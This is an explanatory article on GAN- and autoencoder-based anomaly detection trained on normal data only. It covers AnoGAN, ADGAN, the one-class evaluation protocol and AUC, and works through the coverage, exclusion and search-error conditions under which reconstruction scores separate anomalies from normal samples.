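# Testing for anomalies with a generator trained only on normal data

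## Background: generators, latent codes and learning from normal examples only

Anomaly detection means finding observations that differ considerably from what is normal for a system, such as a fraudulent card payment, a cracked part on a production line, or a lesion in a medical scan. One family of methods uses a generative model, a neural network that produces new samples resembling its training data. These methods train the model on normal examples only. For each new sample, they find the closest version the model can produce and classify the sample as abnormal if the two are still far apart.

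In this literature, *normal data* are the examples that define what is ordinary for a given task. The term does not refer to the normal distribution. An *anomaly* is a sample from some other process.

### Why detectors train on normal data alone

There are usually too few anomalies for the more direct approach of training a classifier on labelled examples of both normal and anomalous data. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that anomalous events are rare, that most datasets have no labels identifying them, and that anomalies vary so much that a complete model of them is hard to learn. Deliberately producing more anomalies is mostly not an option. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* that many anomalies coincide with critical failures or hazardous events, which makes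 labelling them costly.

Even when examples of faults are available, a classifier trained on one machine may not work on another. In the mid-1990s, Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues at Siemens wanted a cheap monitor for electric motors. In *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction*, they trained several networks on the frequency spectrum of one motor's supply current in four conditions: healthy, unbalanced, with a broken rotor bar, and with a hole in a bearing. The networks were right 92 to 100 per cent of the time on new recordings from that motor, but only 25 to 55 per cent of the time on a second motor. The group judged even the best of the second motor's results to be about chance. Their product would have to monitor motors that had never failed, so they dropped the classifier and fitted a model to each motor's own healthy spectra.

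Classifiers have a second weakness, which TU Delft's *One-class Classification* illustrates with fruit. A classifier that separates apples from pears will call a stray object a pear if it falls on the pear side of the line. A detector that describes a single class can reject the object.

Learning from normal data alone has drawbacks. Ruff and colleagues note that in biomedical data, healthy people often differ from one another as much as they differ from patients, or more. What counts as normal can also change, for instance when the lighting changes or a hospital buys its scanner from a different manufacturer. The detector flags deviations whether or not they matter, so someone still has to find out which ones do.

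Researchers disagree on what to call normal-only training. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, call it semi-supervised, use "unsupervised" only for training on a mixed pool of normal samples and anomalies, and mention that older papers say one-class classification. Ruff and colleagues call this use of "semi-supervised" "confusing terminology". They apply the term to detectors trained on a large unlabelled set plus some labelled examples, including anomalies, and treat normal-only training as effectively unsupervised, because training data known to be clean are rare in practice. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead distinguish novelty detection, which starts from a clean training set, from anomaly detection, where the training set may contain a few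 anomalies.

What matters for the argument is the last point, and Ruff and colleagues give it a simple form. They write the distribution of the training data as

$$P = (1-\eta)\,P^{+} + \eta\,P^{-},$$

where $P^{+}$ is the normal process, $P^{-}$ the source of the anomalies and $\eta$ the share of contamination. Normal-only training means $\eta = 0$. If $\eta$ is above zero, training fits the model partly to the very things that it should later fail to reproduce.

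### Generators and the GAN

A generator is a network $G$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$, the latent code, into a sample $G(z)$. For example, each image in MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers, while the code might have 100. The latent space is the set of all codes, and the range of $G$ is the set of all samples that $G$ can produce from the allowed codes.

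A small change in the code makes a small change in the image, so the generator's range resembles a thin, curved sheet inside the space of all possible images. The code has 100 numbers, so the sheet has at most 100 dimensions, while the image space has 784. Almost all possible images therefore lie off the sheet, though perhaps not by much. The hope that the sheet runs through the normal data rests on what Ruff and colleagues call the manifold assumption, that real data lie at least approximately on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For photographs, moving along this surface changes properties such as an object's rotation, colour or shape.

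The generative adversarial network, or GAN, is one way to train a generator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, paired $G$ with another network, the discriminator $D$, which takes in a sample and outputs a number between 0 and 1: the estimated probability that the sample came from the training data and not from $G$. The two networks share one objective and pull it in opposite directions:

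$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is an average over real samples, and it is highest when $D$ outputs 1 for all of them. The second is an average over randomly drawn codes, and it is highest when $D$ outputs 0 for everything $G$ produces. Training adjusts $D$ to raise the sum and $G$ to lower it. Since $G$ appears only in the second term, it can lower the sum only by producing samples that $D$ rates as real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared $G$ to counterfeiters and $D$ to police, with both improving until the fake notes can't be distinguished from real ones. In practice, training alternates between updating $D$ and updating $G$, and their experiments used one step of each.

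They also proved where the process should end. For a fixed generator with output distribution $p_g$, the best discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}.$$

Substituting this into the objective leaves a function of $G$ alone, which reaches its minimum, $-\log 4$, only when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$. At that point $D$ outputs one half everywhere. If the training set contains only normal data, a generator at this optimum produces only normal samples, which makes it attractive for anomaly detection.

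The proof, however, assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. Neither holds in real training, and Goodfellow and colleagues warned that $G$ can map too many codes to the same output. Testing a sample is also harder because their GAN gives no explicit probability for a given $x$ and has no component that maps $x$ back to a code.

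### Autoencoders

An autoencoder has the way back built in. An encoder $e$ compresses a sample to a latent code, and a decoder, which plays the part of $G$, rebuilds the sample from that code. Training minimises the average squared difference between samples and their rebuilt versions, and the same quantity then serves as the anomaly score of a new sample:

$$s(x) = \|x - G(e(x))\|^2$$

Suppose an image has three pixels with values 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, and its reproduction has 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6. The residual, the difference between the two, is 0.1, 0 and 0.2. The score is the sum of the squared residuals, 0.01 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.05. Bouman and Heskes divide this sum by the number of pixels, which doesn't change the ranking of samples if they are all the same size.

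An autoencoder needs some restriction because, as Ruff and colleagues observe, it could otherwise minimise its reconstruction error by copying its input to its output, learning nothing about the data. It would then reproduce anomalies perfectly too. The usual remedy is a bottleneck, a code much shorter than the sample, so that the network can keep only the regularities of its training set. The detector also assumes, as Salehi and colleagues spell out, that the network rebuilds unseen normal samples as precisely as those it trained on, and that it rebuilds anomalies less precisely.

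*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a distribution over possible codes for each sample. Training balances the reconstruction error against a penalty on distributions that differ from one fixed Gaussian. A code drawn at random from that Gaussian should then decode into a plausible new sample, so the decoder also works as a generator.

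### The one-class protocol and the AUC

Anomalies are scarce for testing as well as for training, so researchers often use a classification dataset instead, such as MNIST or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle), and treat one class as normal. They train the model on that class alone, say the digit 3 in MNIST. They then test it on unseen 3s and the other nine digits, which count as anomalies. They usually repeat this with each class and average the results.

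The protocol is easy to run and repeat, but it is a poor imitation of real anomaly detection. Ruff and colleagues object that anomalies made in this way are too much alike to resemble real ones, and that simple low-level faults such as added noise may go untested. For example, testing whether a detector can separate 3s from 7s doesn't show how it would handle a smudged 3. The CIFAR-10 test set also has 1,000 images per class, so one normal class is tested against 9,000 anomalies, even though normal-only training was motivated by anomalies being rare.

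The usual measure of success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. *Applications of Generative Adversarial Networks in Anomaly Detection* (Sabuhi, Bezemer and colleagues, 2021), a review of 128 papers, found that 53 per cent reported it. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal sample, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If four normal samples score 2, 3, 5 and 8, and three anomalies score 4, 9 and 10, there are twelve pairs of one anomaly and one normal sample. The anomaly with a score of 4 scores higher than two of the normal samples, and the other two anomalies score higher than all four. The anomaly has the higher score in ten of the twelve pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83.

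Calculating the AUC does not require a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing methods but less helpful for judging whether one works well enough to use. Someone running the detector above must still choose a threshold. A threshold of 6 would catch two of the three anomalies and raise one false alarm.

The AUC also does not depend on how rare anomalies are, although their rarity strongly affects how useful an alarm is. If a detector catches 90 per cent of anomalies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal samples, and one sample in a thousand is an anomaly, it will raise 90 true alarms and 4,995 false ones in 100,000 samples. Ruff and colleagues therefore prefer a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are correct, for very unbalanced test sets.

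An AUC below 0.5 means that anomalies tend to score lower than normal samples. Ruff and colleagues trained autoencoders on MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of factory products with real defects, and got an AUC of 0.95 for bottles but 0.35 for zippers. A randomly chosen faulty zipper would usually score as more normal than an intact one. When results vary this much between classes, their average is a poor guide to how the method will do on the next product.

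### Ancestors of the idea

Testing a sample by trying to reconstruct it is older than deep generators. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the flat subspace of a chosen dimension that lies closest to the training data, and the squared distance from a new sample to that subspace can be used as its anomaly score. Ruff and colleagues regard PCA as the default baseline among reconstruction methods. An autoencoder with only linear layers recovers the same subspace. But Bouman and Heskes prove that an anomaly lying exactly in the subspace scores zero, however far it is from the data.

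Neural versions, called autoassociators, appeared in the 1990s. In *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995) trained one on a single class and expected it to reconstruct members of that class accurately and everything else badly. They based the design on a model of the hippocampus and called the system Hippo. A follow-up, *Supervised Versus Unsupervised Binary-Learning by Feedforward Neural Networks*, states that a new instance belongs to the class if the network generalises to it, and otherwise does not. The autoassociator had been more accurate than a comparable supervised network on two of three real-world problems and equally accurate on the third.

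Petsche and colleagues, whose motor classifier had failed, arrived at the same design independently. Their network compressed about 320 spectral values into 20 hidden units, and the installed system reported a fault when more than five of the last ten averaged spectra had an error over five standard deviations above the training mean. By the time they published, the system was installed at three sites and one real failure had occurred, a clogged filter on a water pump. It raised the average daily score from under one standard deviation above the mean to more than twenty. The increase was large, but one failure is weak evidence that the system works.

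All of these systems rebuild a sample in a single pass through the model. The original GAN design has no way to do this, so AnoGAN, introduced in 2017, searches the latent space for a code that generates a close match to the sample.

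## The view that a sample with no latent code is abnormal

At about the same time, two research groups proposed testing a sample by searching a GAN's latent space for it. Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), at the Medical University of Vienna, introduced AnoGAN in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*. They wanted to find signs of disease in retinal scans without training the model on examples of disease. Deecke, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) described a similar method for images in general, ADGAN, in *Image Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks*. Both methods train a GAN on normal data and then search for a latent code that the generator maps to something close to the new sample. In the words of the ADGAN abstract, "if such a representation is not found, the sample is deemed anomalous".

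### The argument

Deecke and colleagues make the argument most explicitly. Suppose the generator has captured the distribution of the normal data. If a new sample $x$ comes from that distribution, there should be a code $z$ for which $G(z) \approx x$. Samples far from the normal data should have no such code, or at least the codes that produce them should take up only a small part of the latent distribution. This is because the discriminator would easily classify such samples as fake, so GAN training should steer the generator away from them. If no matching code exists, "or if such a z is difficult to find", they infer that the sample is an anomaly. They call this a hypothesis and say that the algorithm depends on it.

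The test flags any sample that has no latent code. If every normal sample has a code, then every flagged sample is abnormal. The test will also flag every anomaly if no anomaly has a code.

This view seems more plausible for a GAN than for a plain autoencoder because of adversarial training. An autoencoder's decoder is trained only on the codes of its training samples, so it isn't penalized for turning other codes into abnormal images. A GAN's generator is trained on codes from the whole latent distribution and is penalized whenever the discriminator can tell its output from normal data.

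Schlegl and colleagues treat the test as a matter of degree. They write that the similarity between a sample and its closest match depends on how far the sample follows the distribution that the generator learned. They add that the difference is zero for an ideal normal image only if one assumes "a perfect generator G and a perfect mapping to latent space". Real generators and searches are imperfect, so normal images leave a residual too. The practical claim is therefore that anomalies should leave larger residuals than normal samples do, which is weaker than the view in this section's title.

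Suppose a generator has learned only from scans of retinas without fluid, and the scan being tested shows a pocket of fluid. The closest image the generator can produce should be a similar retina without the pocket, so subtracting one image from the other should leave the fluid. *A Survey on GANs for Anomaly Detection* (Di Mattia, Galeone and colleagues, 2019) gives the general premise that a generator trained to make normal samples will produce a non-anomalous version of an anomalous image, and the difference between the two will highlight the anomaly. Huang and colleagues still present this as the basic idea for GANs in anomaly detection in their 2025 survey.

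### How the search works

Since a GAN has no encoder, AnoGAN finds the code by trial and correction:

1. Draw a code $z_1$ at random and generate the image $G(z_1)$.
2. Compute a loss, a number that measures how badly $G(z_1)$ matches the sample $x$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would change if each number in the code changed slightly, and move the code a little in the direction that lowers it. This gives $z_2$.
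4. Repeat. Schlegl and colleagues used 500 steps and took the image from the last code as the reproduction.

Backpropagation computes the gradients, as it does in training, but the weights of both networks stay fixed and only the code changes. Nearby codes produce similar images, so a small move in the right direction usually brings a small improvement.

A toy generator shows both outcomes. Suppose images have two pixels and $G(z) = (z, z)$ for codes between 0 and 1, so the generator can only make images with equal pixels. The loss is the sum of the absolute pixel differences between the generated image and the sample. For the sample (0.4, 0.4), a search that starts at $z = 0.9$ has a loss of 1.0 and a slope of 2. If each step lowers the code by 0.05 times the slope, the code goes to 0.8, then 0.7, and reaches 0.4 after five steps, where the loss is zero. For the sample (0.9, 0.1), every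 code from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a loss of 0.8, and every other code gives a larger one, so the search can't get the loss below 0.8 however long it runs.

The pixel difference in this example is the first of AnoGAN's two losses, the residual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(z) = \sum |x - G(z)|,$$

where the sum runs over all pixels. The other, the discrimination loss, makes use of the trained discriminator. A discriminator processes an image in layers, and an intermediate layer holds a long list of numbers, called features, that describe the image's content. Writing $f$ for the output of such a layer,

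$$\mathcal{L}_D(z) = \sum |f(x) - f(G(z))|.$$

According to Schlegl and colleagues, this second loss is meant to keep the generated image on the surface of normal images that the model has learned. It would be unnecessary with a perfect generator, because every code would give a normal image. But a real generator produces some poor images, and without this loss the search might settle on one because its pixels happen to match those of the image being tested.

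The group adapted this part from earlier work on inpainting, which means filling in missing regions of a picture. The inpainting method fed $G(z)$ through the whole discriminator and adjusted the code to make the discriminator more likely to classify the image as real. That loss depends only on the generated image. AnoGAN's version compares the features of the generated image with those of the sample, so it uses much more information than a single real-or-fake classification.

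The total loss is a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_R(z) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_D(z), \qquad \lambda = 0.1,$$

and its value at the last step is the anomaly score. In the three-pixel example of the previous section, the residual was 0.1, 0 and 0.2, which gives a residual loss of 0.3. If the features differ by 1.5 in total, the score is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.42. The features contribute 0.15 of that, more than a third, so a weight of 0.1 doesn't mean that they make up a tenth of the score. Their share depends on how large the numbers in the chosen layer are. The group settled on 0.1 after experiments with photographs of faces and then used it for retinas.

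ADGAN drops the discriminator after training and scores a sample only by its pixel differences, which Deecke and colleagues squared and summed. The method can therefore use any generator that has usable gradients, including the decoder of a variational autoencoder. Deecke and colleagues chose a Wasserstein GAN for their experiments because they found it much more stable. This variant trains the generator to reduce the work needed to move the distribution of generated samples onto that of the training data. Each latent code had 256 numbers.

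ADGAN's search also differs from AnoGAN's in two ways. First, it starts from 64 random codes instead of one, because the loss can have many local minima and a single search may settle in a poor one even if a much better code exists elsewhere. ADGAN takes only five steps from each start, for a total of 320 per image, compared with AnoGAN's 500. More steps helped, but the gain levelled off quickly, and five was a compromise between accuracy and running time.

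The second is that ADGAN adjusts the generator's weights during the search, along with the code. This gives the generator some extra freedom to match the sample. The changes are temporary: before the next test image, the algorithm restores the weights that came out of training. With $z_j$ and $\theta_j$ as the code and the weights at the end of search $j$, the score is the average

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{j=1}^{64} \|x - G_{\theta_j}(z_j)\|^2 .$$

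Adjusting the weights is somewhat at odds with the test's premise that the generator cannot produce anomalies, since the search changes the generator to match the sample more closely. With enough steps, a network with adjustable weights could probably fit almost any single image. Deecke and colleagues nevertheless found that the adjustments improved detection, presumably because five steps are enough to refine a near match but too few to produce a new kind of image.

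This also changes what the score measures. One would test whether a code exists at all by taking the smallest of the 64 losses. An average taken after five steps also depends on how quickly the search gets close and from how many starting points, so it mostly measures the second half of the hypothesis, that codes for anomalies are hard to find.

### The retina experiment

The Vienna group tested AnoGAN on scans from optical coherence tomography, which uses light to image the layers of the retina in cross-section. They took 270 scans of healthy people, flattened the retina in each to reduce the effect of differences in its curve and position, and cut out a million patches of 64 by 64 pixels for training. The test set had 8,192 patches from 20 other cases, ten healthy and ten with fluid in the retina. Retina specialists had marked the fluid in the diseased scans, but the model never had access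 to these marks. A patch counted as anomalous if even one of its 4,096 pixels was marked.

Schlegl and colleagues compared AnoGAN with three alternatives. The first used the same trained GAN with the older discrimination loss from inpainting. The second replaced the GAN with an adversarial autoencoder, which also trains against a discriminator but has an encoder to supply the code. The third skipped the search and used the discriminator's output for the sample as the score.

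| Method | AUC | Fluid patches caught | Fluid-free patches passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnoGAN | 0.89 | 73% | 89% |
| Same GAN, older discrimination loss | 0.88 | 76% | 85% |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 0.73 | 70% | 67% |
| Discriminator alone | 0.72 | 51% | 90% |

An AUC of 0.89 with no labelled lesions in training was a good result for a first attempt. The gap between AnoGAN and the adversarial autoencoder also fits the argument. The autoencoder is faster because it needs no search, but the group found that it tended to over-adapt to anomalous images, reproducing them too well.

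The new discrimination loss, however, added almost nothing. Most of the method's performance came from the simple step of finding the nearest image and subtracting it. Schlegl and colleagues attributed the near tie in the first two rows to the residual, which performed well in both, and concluded that the residual loss alone gives good results in the search.

The 8,192 patches come from only 20 cases, and patches from the same eye resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 8,192 independent patches would. The percentages in the table also assume a favourable threshold. For each method, the group chose the point on the curve with the best combined rate of fluid caught and fluid-free patches passed, which requires labelled anomalies. A hospital without them would have to set the threshold some other way. Even at its best threshold, AnoGAN missed about a quarter of the patches with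 fluid and flagged about one in nine of those without.

Another limitation is that the labels covered only fluid, so flagging a patch with some other lesion counted as a mistake. The AUC for disease of any kind might be higher than 0.89, though we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

### Digits, photographs and rooms

Deecke and colleagues tested ADGAN with the one-class protocol, scoring 5,000 randomly chosen test images for each class. Its average AUC was 0.968 on the MNIST digits and 0.634 on the CIFAR-10 photographs, according to figures from the ADGAN paper quoted in *DDR-ID* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2020), which compares ADGAN with its own detector. Deecke and colleagues reported that ADGAN outperformed both classical detectors and the deep ones then available, including AnoGAN.

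ADGAN was close to perfect on the digits but not far above guessing on the photographs. Images of the digit 3 are all dark strokes on a plain background and vary in only a few ways, such as slant and thickness. Photographs of birds vary in background, colour, distance and pose, and a generator has to learn all this variation from 5,000 small pictures. Classical methods were also competitive on the photographs. On the full test set, Lin and colleagues report 0.618 for AnoGAN and 0.649 for kernel density estimation, which scores a sample by how sparse the training data are around it.

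The photograph result was also hard to repeat. Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) ran ADGAN as a baseline for *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations* and got an average AUC of 0.553 on CIFAR-10, with cars and trucks below 0.4. On slightly larger photographs of cats and dogs, with one class normal and the other anomalous, the average was 0.494, no better than guessing. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, it was 0.884. They ran ADGAN only once per class because it was slow, and they tested on the full set of images, so the comparison with 0.634 is rough. In both papers, though, ADGAN did well on simple greyscale images and poorly on photographs.

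These early results all come from the first two years of the approach, using small images and the GANs of that time. In the same paper, Golan and El-Yaniv reached 0.860 on CIFAR-10 with a detector that does not use reconstruction. In a later review, Ruff and colleagues found a similar split for AnoGAN, which generally did well on artificially corrupted digits but fell behind a one-class method on photographs of factory products.

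The ADGAN experiments are more useful for the narrower question of whether the search is worth the extra computation. A trained GAN offers two scores that take less computation, one of which is the discriminator's output. With this score, Deecke and colleagues got an average AUC of only 0.625 on MNIST and 0.513 on CIFAR-10. They suggest that a discriminator late in training recognises fakes by tiny checkerboard patterns that the generator's architecture leaves in its images. An anomaly is a real image and has no such patterns, so they don't help the discriminator detect it.

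Schlegl and colleagues judged the same shortcut more favorably, calling its AUC of 0.72 on retinal images good. The difference in judgment may reflect expectations as much as data. In both studies, the discriminator's output performed far worse than the full method.

The other score that takes little compute is the probability of the code where the search ends. ADGAN draws codes from a bell-shaped distribution, so some are more probable than others, and the score assumes that anomalies tend to end up at improbable ones. It reached 0.721 on MNIST and 0.554 on CIFAR-10. To see why it did no better, the group trained a generator with codes of two numbers and plotted the codes that the search found for 500 digits. Normal and anomalous digits were mixed together with no visible structure, although their reconstruction losses differed markedly.

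In that plot, the searches for anomalies ended among the same codes as the searches for normal digits, rather than in remote corners of the latent space. The generated images failed to match the anomalies. Deecke and colleagues had allowed that anomalies might have codes, so long as those codes take up little of the latent distribution. At least for digits, the evidence supports this fallback less than it supports the main form of the premise, that the generator can produce nothing close to an anomaly.

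Deecke and colleagues also trained a generator on bedrooms from LSUN, a large collection of scene photographs. They then scored a mixture of bedrooms and other scenes, such as bridges and conference rooms, with 300 images of each kind. The AUC was 0.641, which is low given how different a bridge looks from a bedroom.

They also ranked images within single categories, such as bedrooms, with no labels marking the odd ones, and judged the result by eye. The highest scores went to pictures with unusual geometry or foreign elements such as a caption. Among the lowest were plain pictures, some "literally just a bed in a room". The ranking is plausible, but plain images are easier for any generator to reproduce, so a low score might reflect simplicity as much as normality. Pictures chosen by eye can't be used to separate the two.

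### Why the approach appealed

The first attraction, as with all normal-only training, was that nobody has to label anomalies. Schlegl and colleagues point out that supervised methods need many annotated lesions and can find only the kinds of lesion that someone has annotated. For many diseases, the known markers are too few or predict too little. A model of healthy anatomy needs only healthy scans, and hospitals have many of these.

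The method needs many normal images for training. Lin and colleagues note that AnoGAN failed to converge on 780 pictures of stop signs because that was too little data for a GAN. Someone also has to decide which scans are healthy. The Vienna group selected its training scans for the absence of fluid, the same sign it later tested for. This was fair, since the model never trained on an example of fluid, but it still relied on expert judgement about the anomaly.

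AnoGAN's residual also shows where the anomaly is, because it is an image in which large values mark the suspicious region. A classifier that only outputs "diseased" with 90 per cent confidence doesn't show a doctor where to look. In the group's published examples, the marked regions agreed well with the specialists' outlines of the fluid. However, the group judged this agreement only by eye, and the AUC of 0.89 is for whole patches, so it doesn't measure how precisely the method draws the boundary of a lesion.

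Di Mattia and colleagues list slow testing and hard-to-interpret scores among AnoGAN's drawbacks. Every new image requires its own run of several hundred optimisation steps, and the score has no upper limit, so a value of, say, 40 means little until one knows the typical scores of normal samples. Later designs replace the search with an encoder trained to produce the code in a single pass.

The largest promise was that the detector would catch kinds of anomaly that nobody had anticipated. Nothing in the training refers to fluid or any other lesion, so whatever makes a scan unlike a healthy one should be equally hard for the generator to produce. There was some evidence for this, because in scans from the diseased group AnoGAN also marked hyperreflective foci, small bright spots in the retina that the specialists had not annotated. Schlegl and colleagues concluded that the model can be expected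 to discover novel anomalies, which researchers could then check as candidate markers of disease.

Two kinds of lesion are a small sample to generalise from, and both differ from healthy tissue in brightness, which a sum of pixel differences easily detects. For an anomaly that changes few pixels, or changes them only slightly, only the argument supports the expectation.

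## The conditions under which the inference holds

The detector labels a sample anomalous when the model fails to reproduce it and normal when the model succeeds. Salehi and colleagues divide the argument for this into two separate assumptions: normal samples have a latent code, and anomalies have none. Either can hold without the other, and the detector's mistakes depend on which one fails.

### The two parts of a score

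Choose a distance $d$ between samples, such as the straight-line distance between two images treated as lists of pixel values. For a sample $x$, let

$$e(x) = \min_{z}\, d(x, G(z))$$

be the smallest distance from $x$ to the range, over all the codes that the method allows. The search ends at some code $\hat z$, which may not be the best one, so the anomaly score is

$$s(x) = d(x, G(\hat z)) = e(x) + g(x).$$

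The extra term $g(x)$ is the search error. It can't be negative, because no allowed code gives a distance below $e(x)$. (This assumes that the generator stays fixed. ADGAN adjusts the weights during the search, so its score can fall below the $e(x)$ of the trained generator.)

Now suppose that every normal sample has $e$ at most $a$ and $g$ at most $b$, and that every anomaly has $e$ at least $m$. Normal samples then score at most $a + b$. Anomalies score at least $m$, since search error can only raise a score. If

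$$a + b < m,$$

any threshold between the two values separates the groups perfectly. With $a = 0.05$, $b = 0.05$ and $m = 0.28$, for example, a threshold of 0.2 works. Coverage means that $a$ is small, so normal samples lie in or near the range. Exclusion means that $m$ is large, so anomalies lie clearly outside it. The search also has to be good enough on normal samples to keep $b$ small. In real data a few samples will break almost any such bound, and the practical question is how many.

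A weaker requirement is that anomalies score higher on average. *Masked Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a detector that hides parts of a sample and scores how improbable the true values are given the rest. The paper analyses false alarms and misses separately, and for misses it assumes that the average anomalous score exceeds the average normal one. This alone does not guarantee that most anomalies score higher than normal samples. If four normal samples all score 2 and four anomalies score 1, 1, 1 and 37, the averages are 2 and 10, but the AUC is only 0.25.

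Autoencoders also have search error, because the encoder picks a code in one pass instead of searching for it, and nothing guarantees that it picks the best one. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a geometric score, which is the distance from a sample to the network's range, from the reconstruction score that the network actually gives. The geometric score is never larger than the reconstruction score, and the two are equal only if the network's output is a nearest point in its range.

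Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, tried to measure the two parts separately. They wanted to recover an image from a few measurements by searching a generator's latent space. To check the search, they ran it on images the generator had made, for which $e$ is zero, and it recovered them almost perfectly. They then ran it on real test images, this time using every pixel. The average squared error per pixel was 0.005 for MNIST digits and 0.020 for celebrity photographs. Allowing for the different pixel scales, both correspond to a typical error of about 7 per cent of the full range of pixel values.

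Bora and colleagues attribute nearly all of this to the distance from the generator's range. That assumes the search works as well on real images as on generated ones, which is plausible but hard to check because nobody knows the best code for a real image.

### A worked example in two dimensions

This example uses the two-pixel generator $G(z) = (z, z)$ again, now with straight-line distance. If the normal data fill the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the codes run from 0 to 1, the generator's range is exactly the set of normal samples. The table adds some faults.

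| Sample | Allowed codes | Code found | $e$ | $g$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.9), anomaly | 0 to 1 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| (5, 5), anomaly | 0 to 1 | 1 | 5.66 | 0 | 5.66 |
| (5, 5), anomaly | any | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.95, 0.95), normal | 0 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| (1, 1), normal | 0 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| (0.5, 0.5), normal | 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

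The method works as expected on the anomaly (0.5, 0.9), whose closest match is (0.7, 0.7), at a distance of $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.28$. The point (5, 5) is much further from the normal data, but it lies on the same line, so its score depends on which codes the method allows. With unrestricted codes, its score is zero, which indicates a perfect match.

If the generator stops at 0.8, it no longer covers the top of the diagonal. The normal point (0.95, 0.95) then scores 0.21, and (1, 1) scores 0.28, the same as the anomaly at (0.5, 0.9), so no threshold can separate them. In the last row, the generator is perfect, but the search stopped at 0.3 when the right code was 0.5, so a normal sample again scores 0.28. Nobody could tell from the score alone whether it came from an anomaly, a gap in the generator's range or a failed search.

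### What an alarm depends on

An alarm rests on the claim that any sample the model can't reproduce is abnormal, or equivalently, that the model can reproduce every normal sample. This requires coverage and a search that works on normal samples, but not exclusion, the inability to generate anomalies. If the generator could also produce half of all anomalies, the test would miss those, but its alarms about the other half would still be correct.

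False alarms therefore come from faults in coverage or in the search. Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard (2018) illustrate a coverage fault in *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN*. They trained a GAN on 100,000 points from seven clusters placed around a circle, and the generator collapsed onto one cluster. A detector built on it would treat ordinary points from the other clusters as anomalies. The researchers warn that such gaps raise the false positive rate.

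Coverage can't require normal samples to lie exactly in the generator's range. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove that if the latent space has fewer dimensions than the samples, the range of a generator built from standard layers has zero volume. Shannon (2020), in *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training*, points out that one well-known image generator turns 512 random numbers into about 3 million output values, and that sensor noise alone is enough to move a real photograph off such a low-dimensional surface. Shannon thinks real images lie close to a surface of this kind but not on it.

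The test therefore needs the tolerance $a$. If it flagged every sample without a perfectly matching code, it would flag practically every normal photograph.

### What a clearance depends on

Clearing a sample as normal requires exclusion, meaning that the generator can't reproduce any anomaly. Gaps in the generator's coverage of normal data don't cause anomalies to be cleared. Neither does a poor search for the closest output, because a search error never lowers a score. An anomaly is missed only when the generator can produce something close enough to it to fall within the threshold.

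Bauer (2026), in *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection*, combines the two claims in one condition on the function $f$ that maps a sample to its reproduction:

$$f(x) = x \iff x \text{ is normal}.$$

Training an autoencoder on normal data minimizes a loss that falls as $f(x)$ gets closer to $x$ for normal samples but, as Bauer notes, leaves the network's behaviour elsewhere largely unconstrained. In the diagonal example, a model whose range is the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and one whose range is the whole line both have zero training error. The training data therefore give no reason to prefer the segment, even though only the segment excludes (5, 5).

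Yamaç and colleagues prove in general that, among all the ranges that contain every normal sample, the one that contains nothing else keeps anomalies as far away as possible. This is because adding points to a range may bring it closer to a given sample but can never move it further away. Excess range can therefore only make a model worse on anomalies, and the reconstruction loss on normal data won't reveal the excess.

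In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) found real cases that resemble (5, 5). They trained an autoencoder with a 16-number code on the digit 0. Some images of other digits had a lower reconstruction error than 48 per cent or more of the unseen zeros, even though people could easily tell them apart. A threshold low enough to catch these digits would also flag about half of the zeros. The AUC was still 0.979, so such cases were uncommon. Denouden and colleagues suggest that these images lie near the surface the model has learned, but far from the training samples.

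The discriminator's penalty on unrealistic samples gives GANs more protection. Arjovsky and Bottou compare adversarial training with maximum-likelihood training, which adjusts a model to maximise the probability of the training data. Maximum likelihood penalises a model extremely heavily for leaving out part of the data and extremely lightly for producing samples that look fake, so it favours coverage over exclusion. At least in theory, the original GAN objective is a symmetric compromise between this weighting and its reverse.

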